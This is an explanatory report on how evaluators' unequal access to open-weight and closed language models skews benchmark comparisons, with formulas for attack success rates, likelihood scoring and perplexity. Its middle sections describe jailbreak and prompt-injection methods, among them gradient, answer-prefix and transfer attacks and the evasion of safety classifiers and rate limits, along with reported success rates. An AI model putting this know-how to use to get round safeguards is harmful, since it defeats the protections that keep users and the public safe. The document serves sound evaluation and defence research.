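# Unequal Access and the Fairness of Comparisons Between Open and Closed AI Models

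## What evaluators can reach in open and closed models

Evaluations of AI language models measure what a model can do and how readily it helps with requests it should refuse. Researchers, companies and governments use the results to rank models, and many rankings include both open-weight and closed models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, called weights, though its developer may keep the training data and code secret. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders can use it only through an application or a programming interface (API). An evaluator can do far more to a downloaded model than to one behind an interface, so a difference between their scores may come from the models, the access, or both.

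*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026), a cybersecurity benchmark, tested models with three requests about each of 430 pieces of vulnerable software: explain the flaw, write a proof of concept that triggers it, and write a working exploit. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, refused none of the 1,290 requests. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra refused all 860 requests for proofs of concept and exploits, plus five of the explanations. Only two of those refusals came from the model itself, and the other 863 came from OpenAI's safeguards around it. Across the seven closed models in the benchmark, provider-level safeguards accounted for 99.5% of all refusals. The results therefore don't show whether OpenAI trained a much more cautious model, because how GPT-6 Astra would behave without those safeguards is unknown.

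Comparing open and closed models is difficult partly because the word "model" can refer to different things. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as a whole system that takes in text, runs a hidden procedure involving one or more language models, and returns text. Its definition of an open-weight model requires the complete weights, a description of the architecture, and enough code to compute the probability of every possible next piece of text.

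### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for evaluators' access come from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and added a category, outside-the-box access, for information about how a developer built and deployed a model.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks carried over from another model, trial-and-error search |
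| Grey-box | Some inner workings, such as the probabilities of possible next words | All black-box methods, plus attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | Weights, activations (the model's internal signals) and gradients (how a small change would alter the output) | All grey-box methods, plus gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning (further training), edits to activations, study of internal mechanisms |
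| Outside-the-box | Training methods, data, code, internal test results, deployment details | Checks on data and methods, and better-aimed tests of the model |

The line between white-box and grey-box access is slightly blurred. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning under white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts some fine-tuning as grey-box, which makes sense when a developer offers it through an interface without sharing the weights.

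Downloadable weights give an evaluator everything in the first three rows of the table. They do not include outside-the-box access, because a developer can publish weights without disclosing anything about the training data. For closed models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations.

Casper and colleagues object to black-box testing mainly because it can reveal failures but cannot prove that there are none. An evaluator can try only a finite number of queries, so failing to find an input that makes the model misbehave guarantees nothing about the inputs nobody tried.

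### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Developers protect models with model-level and system-level safeguards. Model-level safeguards are refusal behaviours that the developer trains into the weights, so every downloaded copy includes them. System-level safeguards operate outside the model and stay on the company's servers. They include classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, monitoring, and account bans.

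Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a safeguard that runs outside the model. Small automated classifiers screen requests to Claude Fable 5 for restricted biology, and when one fires, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which has weaker biological capabilities. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that users who hold a model's weights run it directly, so no outside control can constrain its inputs or outputs. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some businesses will have to add their own safeguards to replicate the protections of OpenAI's API. For that reason, OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card".

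An outsider with black-box access can't study a model separately from its input and output filters, which Casper and colleagues give as an example of the limits of such access. Saebo and colleagues could tell which layer had refused a request, because the API sends a policy message and they had told the models to print a special marker when declining on their own. They could not tell from this what the other layer would have done.

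Evaluators who use an open-weight model through a hosting company can still encounter a content filter. In CyberDualEval, all ten refusals recorded for the open-weight model MiMo V2.6 Pro came from its host's filter.

### What more access does to a result

A stress test reports the best result that the evaluator could get with the methods at hand. Write $s(a,m)$ for the attack success rate of method $a$ on model $m$, meaning the share of harmful requests that the model ends up fulfilling. An evaluator with a set of methods $A$ then reports

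$$R(m,A) = \max_{a \in A} s(a,m).$$

Anything an evaluator can do with black-box access, an evaluator with white-box access can do too. The black-box methods $B$ are a subset of the white-box methods $W$, and the maximum over a larger set is never smaller:

$$R(m,B) \le R(m,W) \le \text{the true worst case}.$$

So every such result is a lower bound, and with unlimited effort it can only rise as access deepens. Now compare an open model $O$, tested with everything, with a closed model $C$, tested with queries alone. The observed gap splits into two parts:

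$$R(O,W) - R(C,B) = \underbrace{R(O,W) - R(C,W)}_{\text{true gap}} + \underbrace{R(C,W) - R(C,B)}_{\text{access gap}}.$$

The access gap is zero or positive, so it always makes the open model look worse. ("True" here means at equal, full access. Even white-box testers can miss things.)

Suppose a company makes two copies of the same weights, releases one for download, and offers the other through an API with no filters. The best query-only attack succeeds 20% of the time on either copy. The best gradient attack succeeds 60% of the time, but evaluators can run it only on the downloadable copy. The published results show 60% for the open model and 20% for the closed one, a 40-point difference that comes entirely from evaluators' access because the models are identical.

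A real evaluator wouldn't know that the two copies in the example are identical, and would see only the open model's 60% under full access and the closed model's 20% under queries alone. The closed model's full-access figure could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, so the true gap could be anywhere from 40 points in its favour to 40 points against it. The unequal comparison would still show which model is weaker if the closed model had scored 70% under queries alone, because its full-access figure would then be at least 70%, which is worse than the open model's 60%.

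Experiments on real models show access gaps of this size. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) took an open-weight Llama 3 model that answered 70% of questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, and applied methods meant to make it forget that knowledge. The method they rated best lowered the score to 26%. The strongest of five prompt attacks raised it only to 28%, so an evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that the model had lost the knowledge. The strongest of six attacks on the weights or activations raised it to 66%. Two of the prompt attacks were not fully black-box because they used gradients, so an outsider using an API would have had even fewer options.

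The same experiments show why the condition about unlimited effort matters. On the original model, before any forgetting, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack reached 71%. The inequality still holds, because an evaluator with the weights can run both attacks and keep the higher number. But a team that puts all its effort into tampering will report 71%.

The number of attempts matters as much as the method. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They argue that an attack success rate estimates a quantity defined by a threat model, which specifies the requests, what counts as success, and the attacker's constraints and resources. Two rates are comparable only if the quantities they estimate are comparable.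 Otherwise, comparing them is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. The paper covers attacks through prompts, not attacks on weights, but access fits easily among the constraints it describes. Access can also limit the number of tries, because APIs often cap how fast users can send queries.

### Why the bias can run either way

Limited access can make a closed model look safer in a safety test, because weaker attacks find fewer failures. In a capability test, it can make the model look less able. CyberDualEval counts a refusal as a failed task. On the requests that the researchers classed as safe, the three open-weight models solved 62% to 68%, more than any of the seven closed models. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 solved 78% of the safe requests that got through without a refusal, but only 38% got through. The 78% is also a poor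 estimate of its ability, because those requests were all explanation tasks, while the open-weight models also had to write proofs of concept.

Closed models came out ahead in a different set of cyber tests, run with their filters off. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes for AI testing published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which its developer was about to release as an open-weight model (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The institutes disabled the system-level safeguards on the American closed models to measure their maximal capabilities. The most cyber-capable of these models completed an average of 28.5 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while Kimi K3 completed 17. On 41 tasks against a browser engine, the leading models reached the most severe kind of exploit 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. The models and tasks differ from those in CyberDualEval,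 so the filters may not explain the whole reversal. But a filter that blocks every exploit request guarantees a score of zero on exploits, whatever the model can do, and five of the closed models in CyberDualEval scored zero.

Closed models can also look more capable than they are. Michaelov and colleagues note that a commercial service may add components to its language model, such as web search, knowledge bases and hidden instructions, and they cite earlier work in which a calculator improved a system's arithmetic. An evaluator who sees only the final answer credits the model with the calculator's work. Even when the tools are visible, they can differ between open and closed models. Saebo and colleagues ran the Claude and GPT models in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models, but ran the open-weight models in a generic agent.

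Published comparisons reach different conclusions about whether there is a safety gap between open and closed models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a median violation rate of 23.7% for 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for 46 open-weight ones. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which tests models as agents, found no simple separation. An open-weight Llama model did worst, but some closed models also performed badly, and the open-weight GLM-5.1 came second only to the Claude series. Even with equal access, neither result would show whether openness itself affects safety, because models are not randomly assigned to be open or closed, as Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note in *EvalSafetyGap*. The groups can differ in size, age and safety training, and the health attendant study treats model size and release date as possible explanations.

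### Two ways to compare

A matched-access comparison tests every model with only the methods available for all of them, which usually means black-box methods. It shows which model holds up better against the same outsider with the same tools. In the invented example, it correctly gives 20% for both copies. NIST, the American standards agency, has published roughly this kind of comparison. Under one common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while American reference models complied with 8%. Different attack methods can't explain that gap, though filters around a model still could.

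A best-available comparison tests each model with the strongest methods its access allows. It measures exposure, meaning what someone outside the company can get out of the model today. In the invented example, 60% and 20% are the right figures for exposure because the public cannot run the gradient attack on the API copy. They are not evidence that the company trained one copy better.

Both comparisons have drawbacks. The matched comparison leaves out what evaluators know about the open model, and two models that score the same when evaluators can only query them may differ widely when evaluators have full access. The best-available comparison is valid only while access stays the same. If someone steals the closed model's weights, or the developer starts selling fine-tuning, the 20% figure is out of date.

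### What the score describes

An evaluator also has to decide whether to test the bare model, the deployed service, or the worst case after modification. The bare model is the weights as released, with their trained refusals but no outside filters. The deployed service is those weights plus everything the company puts around them. The worst case is what the model does after someone has deliberately trained the safeguards out of it.

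Suppose the company in the invented example adds an API filter that stops nine in ten of the successful attacks. The closed copy's score drops from 20% to 2%. The filter has made the service safer without changing the bare model.

Evaluators can reach all three with an open-weight model. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b as released and found it below the company's thresholds for high capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It then fine-tuned the model adversarially, as an attacker might, and concluded that even this version did not reach the thresholds for biological and chemical risk or cyber risk. Outsiders can normally reach only the service for a closed model, unless the developer switches the safeguards off for them, as it did for the two government institutes.

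In June 2026, evaluators of Claude Fable 5 had to choose how to handle refusals. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the API refused a flagged prompt, evaluators could either score the task as failed or have the weaker Opus 4.8 retry it. Some tried to measure Fable 5 without Opus 4.8's influence, and others scored the product with its refusals and fallbacks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement that in sessions without a fallback, Fable 5 performs effectively the same as its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. A leaderboard can therefore show different scores on the flagged tasks for two models of nearly equal ability.

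## How access limits the strength of attacks

In an adversarial test, the evaluator starts with a request that the model refuses and searches for a change that gets an answer. Deeper access makes this search easier because each attempt shows more about how close it came to working, and because the evaluator can change more than the prompt.

| Attack | Access to the target | What guides the search |
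|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided | Weights | Estimates of how each small change to the prompt would affect the answer |
| On internal activations | Weights | The same kind of estimates, for changes to the model's internal signals |
| Probability-guided | Probabilities of possible next words | Small changes in the chance of a compliant answer |
| Answer prefix | Control over how the model's answer begins | Trial and error with different openings |
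| Automated query-only | Prompts and replies | Replies, usually scored by another model |
| Human red-teaming | Prompts and replies | Replies and experience |
| Transfer | Prompts and replies, plus the weights of a different model | Results on the other model |

### Why more access makes the search cheaper

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient attack on language models, comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It adds a short string to a harmful request and adjusts it piece by piece until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The pieces are tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Attacks of this kind try to minimise a loss, which *Claudini* (2026), a study of attack algorithms, writes essentially as

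$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

Here $x$ is the whole input, including the added string, and $t_1, \dots, t_T$ are the tokens the attacker wants the answer to start with. The loss falls as that opening becomes more likely.

Suppose an attacker is editing a string of 20 tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000. The attacker can change one token in about two million ways. Without gradients, the attacker has to run the model once per change to learn its effect. Gradients let the attacker estimate the effects of all two million changes from one forward and one backward pass, which together take about three times as much computation as a single run.

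The estimates are rough, though, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and swapping one word for another isn't tiny. The attack therefore still has to run the model on a shortlist of candidates. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, count 256,000 queries for GCG to optimise 20 tokens (500 steps of 512 queries each). Casper and colleagues report that gradient attacks dominate in image recognition because pixels can change by tiny amounts. They consider several black-box methods competitive against language models.

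Attacks on activations avoid this problem because the evaluator changes the model's internal signals directly instead of the text. These signals are continuous numbers, so gradients work well on them. Casper and colleagues argue that some failures are easier to find this way, and that a model which withstands such attacks deserves more confidence. A successful attack is harder to interpret, because there may be no prompt that produces the same internal state. It shows what someone with the weights could do, which may be more than an API user could. Attacks on the input can have this problem too. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for robustness research, warns that some attacks work only as token sequences that no typed text can produce.

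Probabilities are less informative than gradients, but they still help an attacker a lot. When a model refuses, they might show that a change to the prompt raised the chance of an agreeing first word from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. The attacker then knows to keep the change, which the text of the refusal alone would not reveal. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used this signal to guide a random search. Anthropic's Claude models did not return probabilities, so the researchers attacked them with transferred prompts or answer prefixes instead, and still reported a 100% success rate.

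In an answer-prefix attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. Language models write one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. Safety training often teaches a model to open with a refusal, but if the attacker has already written a compliant opening, the model tends to continue it. Anyone who runs a model locally can control the opening. Some companies' APIs also allow this, but the provider can withdraw that permission.

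Query-only attacks need only the access an ordinary user has. In PAIR, a widely used example, a second language model reads the target's reply and rewrites the prompt. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent instead edits the program that produces the attacks and keeps an edit if the score improves. Human red-teamers have the same access and rely on experience and imagination.

In a transfer attack, the evaluator develops an attack on an open model, where gradients are available, and then uses it on a closed one. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that several of the most effective attacks on leading closed models, including GPT-4, were developed this way.

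Attacks can lose much of their strength when transferred to another model. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) built GCG attacks that succeeded on 99% of harmful requests against a very small Qwen2.5 model. When transferred to the larger Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed target, the attacks succeeded on 15%. Success levelled off early, so further optimisation on the small model would probably not have helped. The 84-point drop probably overstates the effect of transfer, because Qwen3-8B may also be a harder target. GCG succeeded only 36% of the time even when run directly on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family.

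Unequal access affects any benchmark that builds its attacks on open models. *PHANTOM* (2026) generates attacks on open models that handle both images and text, then sends them through APIs to closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Its tests of open models focus on the ones used to generate the attacks, so those models face attacks made for them and the closed models do not. If the open models did worse, that alone would not show that they were less robust.

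### Testing the same model at different depths

To isolate the effect of access, a study has to keep the model, the requests and the scoring fixed and vary only the attacker's access. *HarmBench* (2024) helped standardize scoring by running 18 attack methods on 33 models in one framework. But methods that need different access usually differ in other ways too. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses one black-box, one grey-box and one white-box attack, so a difference between levels could come from the access or from the quality of the attacks.

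*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) has the cleanest comparison for a single step in access. It tests 50 open-weight models with and without control over the start of the answer. Each of 179 harmful requests was tried 115 times with a prefix, using 23 kinds in five versions each. The control condition repeated the plain request 115 times, so the prefixes had no advantage from extra attempts.

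Among the large recent models, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests at least once even without a prefix. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused far more consistently. With all the prefixes available, the attack success rate approached 100% on nearly every model and reached 75% on the most resistant one, the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. For models that had refused almost everything, whether they looked safe depended mostly on whether the attacker was allowed to use prefixes.

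Attack success also depended on the design of the prefix. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b complied with 25% of requests when the prefix was placed at the start of its reasoning, and with at least 99% when the attack skipped the reasoning. Skipping the reasoning also made the model worse at mathematics. On a test where it normally scored 96.2%, almost all the prefixes lowered its score by between 10 and 54 points. A 99% success rate may therefore overstate how much help an attacker would get with a hard problem, although Struppek and colleagues note that many harmful requests call for facts more than reasoning.

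Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of prompt attacks, give figures for a larger increase in access, from queries alone to full access. They ran 16 query-only attacks on 11 models. On the five models they ran locally, they also ran four attacks that need the weights. They used the same 100 requests and the same automated judge for every model. The table shows the success rate of the strongest attack in each group.

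| Open-weight model | Best of 16 query-only attacks | Best of 4 attacks that need weights | Best of all 20 | Gain from access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 71% | 81% | 81% | 10 points |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 85% | 96% | 96% | 11 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 98% | 98% | 8 points |
| Phi-4-instruct | 80% | 81% | 81% | 1 point |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 78% | 97% | 0 points |

The last column is the access gap from the previous section, measured on real models. It averages six points, far less than the 40 points in the invented example. One reason is that the query-only attacks had already succeeded on at least 71% of the requests, leaving little room for improvement. Part of the gain may also come from the number of attacks rather than access, since the best of 20 attacks would tend to beat the best of 16. The four white-box attacks also logged about 59 queries per request on average, while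 the groups of query-only attacks logged between one and four. The gap could be much larger on a model that resists ordinary prompts well, as it was for the prefixes.

The same study found a problem with matched comparisons. Many attacks disguise a harmful request, for instance as code or scrambled text, and the model has to decode it before it can comply. In 20.3% of the tests on the five local models, which are small, the model gave no harmful answer to a disguised request that it had answered harmfully when asked plainly. The figure was 4.2% for the six models tested through APIs. Some of the small models hadn't understood the question. Giving every model the same attack therefore doesn't make the test equally hard for all of them, and a weak model can get a better safety score because it fails to understand the request.

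### When query-only attacks win

White-box access does not guarantee a stronger attack. Besides the transfer experiment, Ehghaghi and colleagues tested nine open models directly with GCG, which is a white-box attack, and with two query-only attacks, PAIR and a set of ready-made templates that rephrase or encode the request. Each attack could take up to ten steps. On every model, at least one query-only attack did as well as GCG or better. On Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded on 36% of requests and PAIR on 98%.

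Ten steps is very few for GCG. With 128 candidates per step, it tried at most 1,280 strings per request, compared with the 256,000 queries that Nasr and colleagues give as its usual budget. A longer run would probably have done better, but it would also have taken more computation. To reach a 50% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GCG already needed about ten times as much computation as PAIR and about 18 times as much as the templates.

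Measuring only computation understates the effort behind the templates, because people had to invent them first. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) makes the general point that a list of ready-made attacks would count as requiring no computation. However, an attacker who can copy the templates from a published paper does need little effort to use them.

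The choice of attack can reverse a ranking. GCG succeeded on 36% of requests against Qwen3-4B and 67% against Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra safety training, so an evaluator who ran only GCG would conclude that the training had backfired. The other attacks succeeded less often against the SafeRL version, with PAIR falling from 98% to 75% and the templates from 86% to 83%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the reversal to the safety training data, which consisted of attacks in natural language. GCG tends to produce strings unlike anything in that data. If the evaluator reports the strongest of the three attacks on each model, the figures are 98% for the original and 83% for SafeRL, and the safety training seems to have helped.

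Nasr and colleagues found much the same with a larger effort. They attacked 12 published defences, and for most of these the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Some protect against jailbreaks, where the user tries to get forbidden help. Others protect against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in an email or document that the model will read. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search or human testers. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

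"The Attacker Moves Second" describes current gradient attacks on language models as unreliable and generally recommends attacks that work on the text directly. Against RPO, a defence that uses a protective system prompt, it reports a 98% success rate for a text attack using reinforcement learning and 96% for a gradient attack. On a selected subset of scenarios, human testers succeeded in every case and automated search in 69%. This is strong evidence that people can find weaknesses that algorithms miss, but the testers were more than 500 participants in a competition, and a couple of skilled employees with a week to spare might not do as well.

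More access cannot weaken the best possible attack, but an evaluator who downloads an open model and only runs GCG for an afternoon may underestimate how vulnerable the model is. A comparison with a closed model that hundreds of people have attacked by hand would then be biased in the open model's favour.

### Budget and skill

Two teams with identical access can get very different attack success rates, as *Claudini* shows for white-box attacks. The researchers gave AI agents a library of more than 30 existing attack algorithms and told them to design better ones. They then tested old and new algorithms with equal computation on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI built to screen messages for other models. On 40 harmful queries that the agents had not seen, the best existing algorithm got past the model 48% of the time, and the best new one did so 80% of the time. Against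 Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 82% to 100%.

The improvement came mostly from recombining and tuning known methods. An open model's white-box score can apparently rise by more than 30 points without any change to the model, so it is risky to compare a result from last year's algorithms with one from this year's.

Query-only attacks vary at least as much. Some of them use a helper model to write the prompts. Hong and colleagues changed only the helper in one such attack on Qwen3-8B, and the success rate moved from 27% to 61%. The most capable helper sometimes refused to take part, so it was not the most effective. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) allowed each method up to 12 calls to the target per task. GPT-5's measured black-box misuse rate on a set of hard biosecurity questions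 ranged from 1% to 51%, depending on the method.

A comparison therefore needs a common budget, but it isn't obvious what to count. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that researchers usually evaluate query-only attacks under each method's own budget, which makes it hard to tell whether an attack is efficient or just used more queries. It proposes giving every method the same number of calls to the target. *AdversariaLLM* records queries, elapsed time and computation, and separates the effort of finding a prompt from the effort of sampling answers to it. Nearly all of GCG's effort goes into finding the prompt, while the effort in an attack that sends hundreds of slightly varied questions goes into sampling.

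No unit for measuring an attacker's effort is quite neutral when comparing open and closed models. Allowing every attack the same number of steps favours GCG, because each of its steps includes more than a hundred runs of the model, while allowing the same amount of computation favours templates. Outsiders usually can't calculate the computation used by a closed model, since the standard estimate multiplies the length of the text by the number of parameters, and developers often keep the parameter count secret. In practice, the remaining options are to measure effort in calls to the model, time or money.

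Researchers also disagree about whether an attacker's budget should matter. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, as is standard in security research, because they want to know whether a defence works. They don't consider a defence secure if a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors can break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues reply, in effect, that real attackers have budgets, and that making an attack more expensive could protect people, just as making it less likely to succeed could. The first view suits a comparison of worst cases, but an estimate of how much misuse to expect has to include cost. Including it will usually favour the closed model, because its developer can make each attempt more expensive.

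### What a failed attack on a closed service means

When a classifier guards a closed model, the attacker has to fool both with one prompt, which is harder than fooling the model alone but often possible. Nasr and colleagues attacked four such classifiers with automated search and succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% against the fourth.

However, their search received the detector's verdict and confidence score after every attempt, which showed whether it was getting closer. The same search might do worse against a service that returns only a standard refusal, because that gives an outsider much less information. Knowledge of the defence also helps. MELON is a defence that runs the model twice and compares the actions it takes. The search beat it 76% of the time without information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with full details of its design. The improvement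 required no extra access to the weights. Those details are outside-the-box information, and the developer of a closed service decides who gets them.

Rate limits and bans restrict how many queries an attacker can make. At one query per second, a search of 256,000 queries takes about three days, and the company is likely to notice. The company can also look for patterns across many requests from one account. Brown and colleagues consider this a promising defence against users who spread a harmful task over many innocent-looking questions, though attackers can respond by switching accounts.

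These limits don't apply to a downloaded copy of a model. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature in *Can Open Be Too Open?* and concluded that open weights in particular can raise the success rate of attacks, as can published training data and code.

When an attack on a closed service fails, the defence may be strong or the test may be weak. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 2% of the time, but an attack adapted to it succeeded 96% of the time in the same kind of test. An evaluator who had stopped after the first result would have greatly overestimated the defence. On a closed service, evaluators often have to stop early because their account gets blocked or their money runs out.

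A control experiment can sometimes show whether outside safeguards stopped an attack or whether it would have failed without them. The evaluator runs the same attack on the same model with those safeguards off. If the attack still fails, its failure on the full service is little evidence of how well the safeguards work. If it succeeds with the safeguards off but fails on the full service, the safeguards stopped it, though they may not stop other attacks. On a closed model, evaluators need the developer's help to run this control.

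### One pair of models under two designs

In data from Hong and colleagues, the choice of report design determines whether OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 or the small open-weight Yi-1.5-6B appears safer. A matched-access report would use only the 16 query-only attacks. The strongest of these succeeded on 94% of requests against GPT-4.1 and 85% against Yi, so Yi would appear nine points safer. A best-available report would add the four attacks that require access to a model's weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can run those attacks on GPT-4.1, so its rate would stay at 94%, while Yi's would rise to 96%, making Yi appear two points less safe.

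Both reports would be accurate, but neither supports a strong claim about which model is better trained. The two-point gap is only two requests out of 100. Yi's nine-point lead is also doubtful, because Yi fulfilled 52% of the harmful requests when asked plainly, with no attack, while GPT-4.1 fulfilled only 12%. The attack that worked best on GPT-4.1 encodes the request, and a small model may be unable to follow the encoding. If GPT-4.1's weights were available, its worst result could be anywhere from 94% to 100%, so with equal access it might be slightly safer or slightly less safe than Yi.

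## Scores that need the model's probabilities

The attack success rates in the previous section come from the text that a model writes. Many other evaluations use the probability that the model assigns to every possible next token. Anyone can read these probabilities from a downloaded model, but most closed services return only a few or none. Evaluators can therefore make some standard measurements only on open models, and for others they have to use substitutes that can give a different answer.

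### From logits to probabilities

At each step, a language model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a raw score $z_v$, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials would be about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and their probabilities 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding the same constant to all three logits would not change the probabilities, so a complete list of log-probabilities contains everything in the logits except that constant.

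The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Evaluators usually add the logarithms of these probabilities instead, because the products become extremely small. A model can process a whole string in one pass and return the probability of every token in it, so an evaluator can calculate how likely the model was to write a string even if it never wrote it.

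### Marking a multiple-choice test

In likelihood scoring, the evaluator appends each possible answer $a$ to the question $q$, adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's $n$ tokens, and treats the answer with the highest total as the model's choice:

$$S(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Long answers tend to score lower, because each extra token multiplies the total probability by a number below one. Many evaluators therefore use the average, $S(a)/n$.

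Length normalisation can change whether a model's answer is marked correct. Suppose a question asks which gas plants take in for photosynthesis. The model gives "oxygen" a probability of 25%. It gives "carbon" 20%, and then "dioxide" 90%, so "carbon dioxide" gets 18%. Without normalisation, "oxygen" scores higher and the model is marked wrong. With normalisation, the model is marked right, because the average log-probability per token is −1.39 for "oxygen" and −0.86 for "carbon dioxide". Some evaluators divide by the number of characters instead, to avoid rewarding a model for how it splits words into tokens.

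Another version labels the answers with letters and compares only the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". This removes the length problem, but the model has to match each letter to its answer, which a weak model may fail to do even when it has learned the fact.

None of this works on a service that returns only text. The evaluator has to let the model write an answer and then mark it. Michaelov and colleagues list the usual ways of marking, from exact string matching to asking a second model for a rating, and describe all the automatic ones as brittle and noisy.

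The same model can get quite different scores under the two methods. Suppose it can solve 60% of the questions on a four-option test and does no better than chance on the rest. Likelihood scoring always produces a choice, so the model also gets a quarter of the remaining 40% right by luck, for a total of 70%. If it has to write its answers, and the marking program can't read a tenth of them, its score falls to 63%. But if reasoning first lets the model solve half of the questions it would otherwise have guessed, the score rises to about 77%, even with a tenth of the answers still unreadable.

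A leaderboard that scored an open model by likelihood and an identical closed model by written answers could therefore rank either one higher. Unequal access skews comparisons of attacks in only one direction, but these two scores measure different things, and neither is a bound on the other.

Researchers can score written answers from every model, with the same instructions and the same allowance for reasoning. This seems fair enough for questions about facts or mathematics, since people use the models that way. It works less well for tests that compare two probabilities. To find out whether a model has learned grammar, for example, researchers check whether it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. If a service returns only text, they have to show the model both sentences and ask which is correct.

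Asking the model a question about language is a different task, because the model has to understand the question. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier findings that the question format favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, and warn that it could make closed models look better than most open ones. In their similar example about common sense, someone who forgot a pillow on a camping trip fills an old sweater with something. A useful test is whether the model assigns a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water", although neither may be its first choice. A service that returns only text gives no direct way to compare those probabilities.

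### Perplexity and bits per byte

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a piece of text that the evaluator has chosen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and does the same for every other token in the text. The average negative logarithm of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is its exponential:

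$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

The average is per token, and models divide text differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte document into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, while another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The first model has the lower perplexity. But its total loss is 225, against 200 for the second, so the second model predicted the document better. Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the total by the number of bytes $B$, which is the same for every model:

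$$\mathrm{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B \ln 2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The first model gets 0.325 bits per byte and the second 0.289.

The score also depends on the choice of text. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) notes that evaluators commonly report one figure for text that mixes many kinds of language. If that text contained enough code, a model that improved a lot on code and got slightly worse on everything else could still get a better figure. The Paloma benchmark instead measures a model's fit to 546 domains separately.

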